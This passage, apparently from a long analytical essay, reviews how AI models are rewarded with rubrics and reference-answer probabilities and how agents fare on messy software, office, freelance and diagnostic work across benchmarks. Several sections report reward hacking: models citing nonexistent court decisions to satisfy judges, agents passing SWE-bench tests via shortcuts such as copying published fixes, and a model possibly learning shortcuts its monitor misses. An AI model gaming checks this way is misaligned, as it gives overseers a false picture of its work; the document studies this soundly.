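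A sixth item about clause 14, with a weight of 1.0, would fix this, giving Memo A a score of 0.87 and Memo B 0.81. But whoever writes the rubric would have to notice the clause first, and the next contract will contain a different surprise. Writing a good rubric therefore requires much of the expertise that the training is supposed to teach. An expert can reuse a rubric for thousands of attempts at the same contract, as programmers do with tests, but each new contract needs new items.

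The judge can also be too easy to satisfy. A memo could meet the item about certainty with a standard disclaimer, or get credit for citing a court decision that doesn't exist if the judge doesn't look it up. A model that makes thousands of attempts is likely to use one of these shortcuts, and the reward will then reinforce it.

Rubrics still seem to work better than asking a judge for one overall mark. Gunjal and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on about 3,500 health conversations, then tested it on others using rubrics written by doctors. The model scored 23.9% when trained with an overall mark from 1 to 10, 32.0% with rubrics that a language model wrote without a reference answer, and 35.9% with rubrics written from one. Training with doctors' rubrics gave 34.8%, so the model-written rubrics were no worse when they were based on a reference answer.

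In the main experiments, the same small OpenAI model acted as judge in both training and testing, so some of the improvement could come from learning to write answers that this particular judge scores highly. Rubrics also helped on a set of difficult science questions with multiple-choice answers, where scores depend much less on the judge. There, training with rubrics beat training with an overall mark by up to 7%, compared with up to 31% on the health conversations. Generic rubrics, with items such as "response is concise", did worse than specific ones because they missed what each question needed.

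Developers can use rubrics and automatic checks together. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes an experiment in which combining known answers for closed questions with rubrics for open-ended ones worked better than using either alone. It also describes rubrics that penalise bad reasoning in mathematics even when the final answer is right. Rubrics might therefore help with qualities of code that tests miss, such as readability.

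### When good features don't make good work

Even a long rubric may describe competent work better than it describes excellent work. Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, told Patel in June 2026 that language models are good at telling which of two student essays is more accurate and insightful (Dwarkesh Podcast, *Grant Sanderson*). But he said they may be unable to tell an essay that deserves an A from one that people would want to read. Patel added that a bad essay with all the features of a good one can also fool a judge.

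Patel's explanation is that a reader experiences every sentence of an essay, whereas the user of a program mostly cares whether it works. He also thinks good writing depends on imagining what the reader is thinking. He describes researchers who used long prompts and reinforcement learning to try to get language models to write good flashcards, with little success. A good flashcard has to bring the right idea to mind three months later, so its author has to guess how the reader will be thinking then. Patel admits, though, that he often prefers a model's explanation of a subject to the original text.

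Human judges have similar limits. Évariste Galois, a French mathematician of the early nineteenth century, laid the foundations of group theory as a teenager, but the academy rejected his papers. Sanderson says they were incomplete and hard to follow, and that mathematicians took about a century to agree on what was valuable in them. A reward model that imitated the academy's reviewers would also have given his papers low scores.

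Judging works better when a model can examine work step by step. Patel describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model to find mistakes in proofs written in ordinary language, with a second judge to check that the criticisms were sound. He thinks similar judges have probably helped coding agents write cleaner code. A legal argument also has steps, but lawyers disagree more often than mathematicians about whether a step is valid.

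### Rewarding reasoning that leads to a known answer

Some work has right answers that a simple program can't recognise. Suppose the question is why bridges have gaps between their sections, and the reference answer is "to allow for expansion in hot weather". A program that compares text would mark "because the metal grows when it heats up" as wrong. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using the probabilities that the model itself gives to the reference answer.

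The model first writes its reasoning and an answer. The training program then replaces the model's answer with the reference and records the probability $p_i$ that the model gives to each token of it. The average of these is

$$r = \frac{1}{|y^*|}\sum_{i \in y^*} p_i,$$

where $y^*$ is the reference answer and $|y^*|$ is its length in tokens. If the reasoning led towards the right idea, the reference should now be fairly probable, even if the model would have worded it differently.

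Yu and colleagues average the token probabilities because multiplying them makes the reward depend too much on a single unexpected word. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, the average is 0.54. Raising the first probability to 0.05 increases the average only to 0.55. If they used the cube root of the product instead, the same change would increase the result from 0.18 to 0.32.

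Some reference answers are probable even without reasoning, because they are common phrases or the question reveals them. The program therefore also measures the average without reasoning and subtracts it from the average with reasoning. If the average is 0.54 with reasoning and 0.40 without, the reward is 0.14. If the reasoning made the answer less probable, the reward is zero.

Yu and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on 77,000 questions, none of them in mathematics. Its average score on four tests of general knowledge and reasoning rose from 44.9% to 56.1%, slightly more than the 54.7% it reached when trained with a program that compares answers. Its score on a mathematics test also rose from 63.0% to 78.0%. Models from two other families improved as well.

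This method relaxes the check, but somebody must still know the answer. It works for a science question with one correct explanation and many ways to word it. It would work much less well for the legal memo, because good memos could recommend different strategies. The model would get a higher reward for recommending a strategy closer to the one in the reference memo, even if a different strategy was better for the client.

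### Building places to practise

Even with a good way to score its work, a model needs to be able to repeat the work many times, which is one of Karpathy's conditions for practice. Patel calls this ability to repeat work "grindability". He told Sanderson that people overlook it when they explain why AI has improved so quickly in mathematics, and that the lack of it has held AI back at using websites. A program can easily check whether an order went through, but Amazon would block a model that tried its checkout a thousand times.

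The number of attempts matters when a model rarely succeeds. If a model succeeds 1% of the time, there is a 92% chance that eight attempts will all fail, and with pass-or-fail rewards the model then learns nothing. With 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 63%. A developer can easily run 100 copies of a software project, but no supplier will negotiate the same contract 100 times. Rubrics help a little because they can give some failed attempts more credit than others.

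Patel also explains why the attempts should start from the same conditions. If two copies of an agent begin with identical code and only one passes the tests, the difference must come from what they did. If an agent makes money trading stocks on Tuesday and loses it on Wednesday, the market may have changed, not the agent's behavior. Developers could replay recorded prices, but a recording can't show how other traders would have reacted to the agent.

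Developers therefore build training environments, which are artificial places for agents to practise. An environment for office work might contain a copy of accounting software, invented but realistic invoices, a task, a way to score the result and a way to reset everything. For a negotiation, a second model could play a supplier, though the agent might then learn to exploit that model's weaknesses rather than to negotiate with people.

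In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) describes an industry of companies that build training environments for skills such as using a web browser or making financial models in Excel. He also quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who writes that better benchmark scores partly reflect billions of dollars spent paying experts, including doctors and people with PhDs, to write questions, answers and examples of reasoning. If so, much of a model's improvement in medicine may come from training on medical material rather than from practice on code.

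### Whether models generalise as people do

Ilya Sutskever, who helped found OpenAI and later started Safe Superintelligence, thinks today's methods have a more basic weakness. In November 2025 he told Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", according to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ilya Sutskever*. He compares current models to a student who has memorised every trick for winning programming contests, and contrasts that student with one who has a deeper ability that also works on vague, open-ended problems, as Ojha summarises in *Ilya Declares the End of the Scaling Era*.

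His evidence was that models did extremely well on hard coding tests but could fail to fix a simple bug without adding another. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that he also expected making models a hundred times larger to help, but not to transform what they can do. The bug example is less convincing now that agents have ported the whole of Bun in 11 days. But his main claim is about how far skill spreads beyond what a model has practised, so an agent that becomes excellent after a million attempts doesn't refute it. Hu and colleagues' small model fits the claim well, because training on 40,000 programming problems made it worse at one set of short programs. A person who had solved that many problems would hardly lose the ability to write simple programs.

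Patel draws a similar conclusion from how companies spend their money. He argued in December 2025 that there would be little point in training models separately to use browsers and spreadsheets if they could soon learn on the job as people do. If they couldn't, he argued, they were not close to human-like intelligence, because people don't have to practice with every program they might use before they start work.

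Patel illustrates this with a conversation between a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist's work included looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The AI researcher replied that this was an ordinary image classification problem, so developers could easily train a model for it. Patel agrees, but each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and the biologist has many other small tasks that change from day to day. An employer values a person because nobody has to collect data and run a training process for each of these tasks.

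Companies might have good reasons to train these skills even if a model that learns like a human were close. Teaching a model once to use spreadsheets could be cheaper than having every copy learn at work, and a company can sell the improved model immediately. Patel accepts this for common tools, but he argues that most jobs also depend on knowledge of a particular company, which no developer can build into a model beforehand.

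He also considered the idea that companies only need to build an AI that can do AI research, and that this AI would then find a better way to learn. In December 2025 he called this "super implausible", because an AI without a child's ability to learn would have to solve a problem that people had worked on for decades. By November 2026 he expected something very close to it, having changed his mind about how soon AI could do research.

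### Whether variety could produce general skill

A reader commenting on Patel's essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site suggests that training skill by skill might produce a better learner. A model that practises in enough different environments may learn how to approach new ones instead of learning each one separately. If so, building thousands of environments would be a way to reach general skill, and Patel couldn't use it as evidence that general skill is far away.

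GPT-3 is a good precedent for this. OpenAI trained it only to predict text, but the text was so varied that the model could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. Patel himself cites this as a remarkable ability that nobody has finished improving. Training on varied environments could have a similar effect, although environments cost much more to make than text does to collect.

The experiments with small models give this idea mixed support. When Hu and colleagues divided the 40,000 training problems equally among mathematics, code and other subjects, the model improved by 1.9 percentage points at code but got worse by 3.6 points at mathematics and 2.2 points at the other subjects. This is a weak test of the idea, because it used three kinds of question rather than thousands of environments.

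Yin and colleagues had better results from mixing mathematics and chat. They trained a model on half mathematics prompts and half chat prompts, with one reward model for both. It did about as well at mathematics as with mathematics prompts alone, and its conversation score rose from 34.3 to 54.0. It did even better at mathematics, scoring 83.2 on MATH500, when they trained it first on problems with known answers and then on chat with the reward model.

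Their results also suggest that training needs variety in what it rewards, not only in subject matter. Training on questions with known answers improved conversation much less than training on chat prompts with a reward model, even when the questions covered many subjects. This is probably because the questions rewarded only a correct final answer. A thousand environments for spreadsheets, browsers and databases could have the same limitation if each one rewards only a correct final state. To prepare a model for the legal memo, some environments would have to reward noticing a problem that nobody had asked about.

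One could test the idea by counting how many attempts a model needs in each new environment. If it needs far fewer in the thousandth environment than in the tenth, it is learning how to learn. If the number stays about the same, the model is collecting separate skills, and Patel's argument from December 2025 still holds. The difference would matter to the biologist, who might have only a few dozen labelled slides from a new laboratory.

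## How agents do on the less structured parts of software work

Two short tests could confirm the fix for the Django bug, but no test can confirm that a website is pleasant to use or that a colleague will find its code easy to change next year. Programmers do both kinds of work in the same languages and with the same agents. Comparing the two is therefore a better way to find out how much agents depend on clear goals and automatic checks than comparing software with law, where the training data and tools also differ.

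### Messier tasks

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) rated about 100 software and AI research tasks for "messiness" in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which introduced METR's time horizon. A task got one point for each of 16 properties that tend to make real work harder than benchmark tasks.

| Aspect of the task | Properties that add a point |
|---|---|
| Goals and scoring | The scoring is partly hidden; a program can't do all of it; a useful result has to meet unstated requirements; the agent has no ready way to check its answer |
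| Mistakes and resources | A vital resource is limited; the agent can't easily start again; an early mistake could do permanent harm |
| Surroundings | Things change even if the agent does nothing; causes are hard to identify; an opponent exploits weaknesses; the agent has to coordinate in real time |
| Demands on the agent | It has to seek out information, deal with something novel, modify itself or its tools, or improve its own general ability |
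| Origin | The task comes from real life, and nobody has simplified it |

The average score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

Messier tasks also tended to be longer, so Kwa and colleagues compared agents' success rates with the rates expected from task length alone. In the larger of two sets of tasks, each extra point of messiness lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. At that rate, if agents complete 60% of two-hour tasks with a messiness score of 2, they should complete about 36% of two-hour tasks with a score of 5.

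However, agents improved at a similar rate on cleaner and messier tasks. On tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates in both groups rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025. If agents could do only structured work, progress on the messier tasks should have levelled off. But the study included no tasks with a messiness score above 8, so it can't show whether agents improved as much on the messiest work.

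The ratings may also exaggerate the effect of messiness, because Kwa and colleagues chose properties that they expected to trouble the models of the time. Such expectations can be wrong. In one experiment, they gave the files in a search task meaningless names and made the question less specific. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34% to 50%. The original question mentioned an "AR report", and o1 often searched for that exact phrase, found nothing and guessed. With the vaguer question, it searched more widely.

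### Test scores and human review

Even good tests can miss some of a task's requirements. METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' maintainers an average of 1.3 hours each. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, but when METR's staff reviewed 15 of its attempts, they found none that a project could accept without changes.

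Only four of the 15 attempts had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had problems such as bad formatting, and one still had a fault in its main function. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each one, about a third of the time the original work took. Documentation and formatting were about as bad in the attempts that passed as in those that failed. Getting the code to work and meeting the project's other standards therefore seem to be fairly separate skills, though four attempts are too few to be sure.

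METR (2026) published a larger study in March, in which four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes. The changes addressed 95 issues and came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and they did not know which changes were human-written. They would have accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR scored the models relative to that figure. For example, a model would score 50% if they accepted 34% of its changes.

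Even after this adjustment, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed. Some of the rejected changes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke other code or didn't fix the problem.

Each agent had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and tries again, so METR doesn't claim that the agents couldn't write acceptable code. An agent told that its documentation is missing can write some. The maintainers' acceptance rate seemed to rise about 10 percentage points per year more slowly than the test scores. But when METR counted only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4 points, well within the margin of error.

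### Unstated requirements

In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) at Cognition, which sells a coding agent, tried to build maintainers' standards into a benchmark. Maintainers of 36 projects wrote 150 tasks with short descriptions, then listed what they would require before accepting a change. A change that fails any essential requirement scores zero. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% overall and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks. Stronger models now exist, and Cognition has moved on to version 2.0 of the benchmark, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

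In one task, the agent had to write a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. For multi-line warnings, Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and the old method for the rest. The program printed the right text, so a test of its output would pass. But if somebody later changed the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line of each would go there. The maintainer considered this serious enough to reject the agent's work, although the request hadn't mentioned multi-line warnings.

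Security is another requirement that people often leave unstated. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on code quality, cites a benchmark of 450 tasks based on 150 real security flaws. The best of six leading agents wrote secure, working code for only 25.1% of the tasks.

Simple measures of code structure, such as how deeply code is nested or how many comments it has, don't reveal problems like the faulty warnings. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared changes by five coding agents and by people in real projects. It found that who wrote the code accounted for only about 1% of the variation in nesting depth and about 10% of the variation in the number of comments.

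Unstated requirements may cause less trouble than ordinary mistakes. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen team examined more than 125,000 work sessions in which senior engineers at its own company used a coding assistant. In 20% of their follow-up messages, the engineers rejected what the assistant had just done. A language model attributed 56.6% of these rejections to faulty execution and 21.1% to misunderstanding, so misunderstandings led to about 4% of follow-up messages. These engineers probably wrote clearer requests than most people would, and they could complain only about faults they noticed.

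The Qwen team also tried to train a model's design sense by having it build websites. A program clicked, scrolled and filled in forms on each page, and a second model scored the recording against a checklist. Training on the best of four attempts raised the model's score with human evaluators from 78 to 84, so a model can improve at design without an exact check. But when the second model saw only the code and still pictures, the model being trained learned to write longer and longer code to get higher scores.

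### Passing the tests without solving the problem

Agents sometimes pass tests by taking a shortcut, such as finding the published fix online instead of working one out. The Qwen team studied this by training a model with and without a monitor, a program that reviewed each full session and penalised suspected shortcuts. The table shows average results on three versions of SWE-bench, as percentages of all attempts.

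| Result | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed with a suspected shortcut | 28.57 | 0.56 |
| Passed without one | 40.22 | 60.53 |
| All passes | 68.79 | 61.09 |

With the monitor, the model solved far more problems without a suspected shortcut. But its total test score fell by almost eight points, so anyone who compared only the test scores would have chosen the wrong model.

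The 28.57% applies to one model whose training had rewarded shortcuts, and other agents may take them much less often. Some of the sessions the monitor flagged may also have contained honest solutions. The 0.56% may be too low, because the monitor that counted the shortcuts was also used to train the model, which could have learned shortcuts the monitor misses. The team tried to prevent this by looking for new shortcuts throughout training and adding them to the monitor. *The Verification Horizon* argues that developers will always have to do this, because a stronger model finds new ways to satisfy any fixed check.

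Better tests can help too. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) includes a task involving a Lua interpreter, a program that runs code written in the Lua language. Some of the test programs are supposed to stop with an error, so an interpreter that ignores errors and runs every program to the end can't pass.

### Whether agents save developers time

If code that passes its tests still needs a lot of work, agents may save less time than their scores suggest. In an early 2025 trial by METR, experienced open-source developers chose their own tasks, and METR randomly assigned each one to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

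That result is now out of date. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took an estimated 18% less time for ten developers from the first trial and 4% less for 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero, but the true savings were probably larger. In the trial, 30% to 50% of the developers said they had kept some tasks out because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

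A pilot in November 2026 avoided this problem by giving everyone the same task of speeding up a model-training script. People using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, according to METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). This comparison shows how much newer models can help, but not how long the work would take without AI. Running time is also very easy to measure, so the result may not apply to messier work.

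Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms as they adopted coding assistants and agents. Both made coding more productive, but the firms' software output didn't rise to match. With agents, the reason was code review, in which a colleague checks each change before the firm uses it. People still had to judge the things that tests don't cover, and reviews took longer and involved more comments. A larger share of changes also needed revision.

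### Old systems and new projects

Newport describes a senior engineer who wrote in January that Claude Code had cut a week's task to two days. The engineer later reported that features written with it had crashed his company's product twice, and that his boss would fire him if it happened again. The code had looked reasonable, and he had found it hard to review code he hadn't written. He now writes most of his code by hand.

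Programmers who replied to Newport's article described both failures and successes. One had enjoyed using Claude Code on a new project, but on complicated software for reinsurance contracts, its largest change worked for one case and broke all the others. Other readers who work on new projects said their AI-written code had run for months with no more trouble than human-written code, and one was earning money from it.

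These are only anecdotes, but the pattern has a plausible explanation. A new project has little existing code to break, and its developer can organise it to suit an agent. An old insurance system may contain a rule that somebody added years ago for one client and never explained. Like a new employee, an agent may not know the rule. When Kwa and colleagues tested agents on METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers to fix the same issues. The agents did about as well as one would expect from the contractors' times, and worse than one would expect from the maintainers' times. Part of the difficulty with old systems is therefore that agents lack knowledge that the project could write down.

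METR's second trial doesn't support the idea that new projects benefit more. Its new participants worked on a wider range of projects than the returning developers, including smaller and newer ones, yet their estimated time saving was smaller. The estimates are too uncertain to show that new projects benefit less. A project's age and size alone don't prevent agents from succeeding, as the port of Bun shows, but Bun had unusually thorough tests.

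### Gradual decline and sudden rejection

I think agents do gradually worse as software work becomes less structured. Their success rate falls with each added difficulty, but maintainers would still have accepted about half of the changes that passed the tests.

A gradual decline in skill can cause a sudden drop in accepted work. Suppose a change has to work, include tests, have documentation, follow the project's style and be easy to read. If an agent meets each requirement 80% of the time, independently of the others, it meets all five with probability $0.8^5$, or about 33%. At 60% each, the probability is 8%, and at 95% it is 77%. An agent that is fairly good at everything can therefore have most of its work rejected, and steady improvement in each skill could raise its acceptance rate quickly.

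Reliability can have a similar effect. In a January 2026 note for METR, Kwa points out that some work is so critical and hard to check that an AI must succeed at least 98% of the time to be worth using. Newport's engineer does this kind of work. If an agent's changes are right 90% of the time and he can't tell which ones are wrong, he has to study all of them, and at some point writing the code himself becomes quicker.

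## How agents do on work outside software

Even within software, agents often fall short of professional standards. The rival explanations of their success make different predictions about other work.

If explicit rules help agents succeed at coding, agents can keep improving at code while making little progress in work whose rules nobody has written down, so the gap between coding and other work should last. If automatic checks help, the gap should depend more on the task than on the field. An agent should be good at reconciling accounts and bad at choosing a research project, even one about software. If coding agents are general agents, other computer work should improve along the same path as coding, after a delay.

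An agent that fails most legal tasks today could be two years behind or permanently stuck. A low score therefore fits all these predictions, and the trend in scores is more informative.

### Nine benchmarks in 2025

An early comparison of trends is METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, from July 2025. METR took published scores on nine existing benchmarks, along with measurements or estimates of how long people need for the tasks, and worked out the time horizon that best fitted the scores. The method assumes that an agent with horizon $h$ completes a task of length $t$ with probability

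$$c + (1-c)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\log_2(h/t)}},$$

where $c$ is the chance of guessing the answer and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. On METR's own software tasks, $\beta$ averages about 0.6. If guessing doesn't help, an agent with a two-hour horizon would then complete 77% of half-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks.

| Kind of task | Time horizon in early 2025 | Doubling time |
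|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests and science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Driving (Tesla's system) | Not directly comparable | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | None |

Models' performance on software was fairly typical of the intellectual tasks. They did about as well on difficult science questions, which have right answers but no complete written rules for finding them.

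Computer use was far behind but improving at a similar rate, which is consistent with a delay. If horizons double every four months, a 50-fold gap takes $\log_2 50$, or about 5.6, doublings to close, which is about 23 months. METR likewise put computer use about two years behind. Inaccurate mouse clicks were part of the problem. The paper introducing OSWorld, one of the two computer-use benchmarks, attributed 75% of the failures it examined to them. But agents also did badly on the other benchmark, WebArena, where they could read a page's underlying text.

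Computer use has since caught up on short tasks. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reported that the model completed 75.0% of tasks on a corrected version of OSWorld, compared with 72.4% for people. This supports the idea of a delay, but it fits the checkability view equally well, because a program checks the computer's state at the end of each task. Most of the tasks take a person only a few minutes, so the score doesn't show whether an agent could work for an afternoon in an unfamiliar program.

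Time horizons don't suit every kind of work. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% of those about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend would give the model a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, but only because a question about a long video is often no harder than one about a short one. Similarly, a nurse's shift may last twelve hours but consist of hundreds of short tasks. METR notes that management and nursing are the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, and that the nine benchmarks leave out most of the skills those jobs require.

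### Longer tasks and judgement tasks

By 2026, models were becoming too capable for METR's software tasks to measure well. METR (2026) enlarged the set in January from 170 tasks to 228, but only 31 of the 228 took people eight hours or more. In May, METR added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, is an update with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year. This roughly agrees with the older measurements, which put the horizon of Claude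 Opus 4.5, from late 2025, at almost five hours.

The update also included judgement tasks that matter for automating AI research. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Such designs are hard to check automatically, because a good evaluation has to measure something that matters and be difficult to pass by a shortcut. In another task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

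News accounts differ on how well the models designed evaluations. Faisal says that no model cleared the bar on judgement-heavy work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but also that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Faisal's summary is probably too harsh on the newest models, since the quoted ratings are in METR's own words. The rating and the employees' verdict can both be right if an evaluation can clear the bar without being useful.

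Models have therefore improved at this judgement task within a year but still don't produce evaluations that METR wants to use. METR (2026) saw a similar contrast in June, when it gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Claude Mythos 5. The model solved some that no earlier public model had solved, but on a more open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success and prioritised the wrong information.

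There is much less data on tasks that require judgement than on software tasks. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, it tested the model on an open-ended research task called Sunlight and a benchmark of conceptual argument, among others. But METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. Matt Putz, who worked on the November update, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. One likely reason is the cost of having an expert read every attempt.

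### Freelance projects and office work

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real projects that people had paid freelancers to do, such as drawing architectural plans, animating videos and making games. Human judges compare each result with the professional's work, and the score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index was introduced (Mazeika et al., *Remote Labor Index*, 2025). Thirteen months later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

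This is the strongest evidence against a lasting gap in work on a computer. The result also counts against a strict version of the checkability view, because no set of rules or simple program can determine whether an animation is good. But a program can check parts of many projects, such as whether a video file opens, a floor plan has the right dimensions or a game runs without crashing.

But the agents fell short on more than half of the projects, and the index leaves out jobs that involve teamwork or talking with the client during the project. Each project came with a written brief and whatever files the freelancer had needed, so somebody had already decided what to make.

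OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan et al., 2025) tests AI on more ordinary office work. Experienced professionals from 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a legal brief or a sales forecast. Other professionals then compared the AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. In September 2025, the best model tested, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert 47.6% of the time. By March 2026, GPT-5.4 had reached 83.0%, according to *Introducing GPT-5.4*.

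In autumn 2025, the best scores were 47.6% on GDPval and 2.5% on the freelance projects. The freelance projects were longer, taking people an average of about 29 hours compared with about seven. By METR's formula with $\beta = 0.6$, that difference would lower 47.6% only to about 21%. The rest of the gap probably comes mainly from the kind of work. GDPval asks mostly for documents, slides and spreadsheets, which a model can produce by writing text or code, while many of the freelance projects need careful visual work. The agents on the two benchmarks also differed, so the comparison is rough, but it shows how much a claim about AI's ability to do office work depends on the tasks chosen.

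Neither benchmark shows whether a model could hold a job. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tried six models on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees. The six included the two models that scored highest on Epoch's general index of capability. A model can do many tasks acceptably and still fall short of an employer's standard, because an employer also needs to be able to rely on the next piece of work.

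### Diagnosis

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* that compared its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests before giving a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time and the physicians 36%, although the physicians could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and the physicians 47%, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026).

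Medicine has no explicit rules like Python's grammar, so these results count against the idea that agents need such rules. But every case had a known diagnosis, so developers could score a model's attempts at cases like these and let it practise. The study therefore fits the checkability view well.

The AI scored almost the same on both sets of cases, while the physicians did noticeably worse on the hard ones. A generalist may see a particular rare disease once in a career or never, whereas a language model was trained on text about thousands of rare diseases. Specialists might have scored closer to the AI.

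A simulated case also comes with some of the doctor's work already done. It contains an answer to each question and a result for each test, and it describes the physical exam findings in words. In a clinic, the doctor has to notice that a patient is avoiding a question or that a rash looks wrong. Some patients never get a confirmed diagnosis, so neither the doctor nor an AI would find out whether a guess was right.

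### Real work inside AI companies

OpenAI's agents did worse on tasks that came up in its own research than on METR's original tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model to produce answers).

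Coding was thus among the agents' weaker areas here. Inference code is fairly easy to check, because a program can measure its speed and detect whether its answers have changed. Neither explicit rules nor ease of checking explains why agents did so much better at checking training runs. The more likely reason is that complex inference code is harder.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that time horizons greatly exaggerate what agents can do. Naam compares the companies' internal horizons with horizons estimated for the same models from a general index of capability. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's figures imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

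Tasks that nobody could complete, such as a request to fix a fault that doesn't exist, lower an agent's 80% horizon much more than its 50% horizon. An agent with a five-hour horizon at 50% success and a $\beta$ of 0.6 has an 80% horizon of about 60 minutes. If 15% of the tasks are impossible, the agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, so its 80% horizon falls to about 12 minutes, while its 50% horizon falls by only a third. Naam discusses impossible tasks as an objection, and they could account for part of the gap, though probably not all of it.

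The 50% horizon is a fairer basis for comparison. Completing 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks implies a horizon of roughly two and a half hours, about a sixteenth of a working week. But METR times people who are new to a task, whom it likens to new hires or freelancers. Newcomers to METR's own software took many times as long as its regular maintainers. If OpenAI's figures are the times that its own researchers would need, much of the gap could come from whose time each organisation counted. The agents would still be less useful to OpenAI than "a working week" suggests, because OpenAI could instead use a researcher who already knows the project.

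### How precise time horizons are

METR's estimates have wide margins of error. It put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. For Claude Opus 4.6, the estimate was about 12 hours and the interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). METR had few long tasks, and for many of them it had to guess how long people would take. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks fell within the range of lengths that mattered most at the time. One or two extra successes could therefore raise a model's horizon considerably, and a developer could get them by training on similar tasks in cybersecurity and machine learning.

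METR (2026) found in March that fitting other reasonable curves would lower recent models' estimated 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Leaving out the tasks that were already public lowered Opus 4.6's estimated horizon by 40%.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. METR had averaged only the successful human attempts. Including the failed ones raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. One untested possibility is that METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they should and could make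 the doubling time wrong too.

An error of a factor of two or three can't explain a 50-fold gap between coding and computer use, so the broad comparison between fields is still valid. A twofold difference between fields would mean little, because error alone could produce it.

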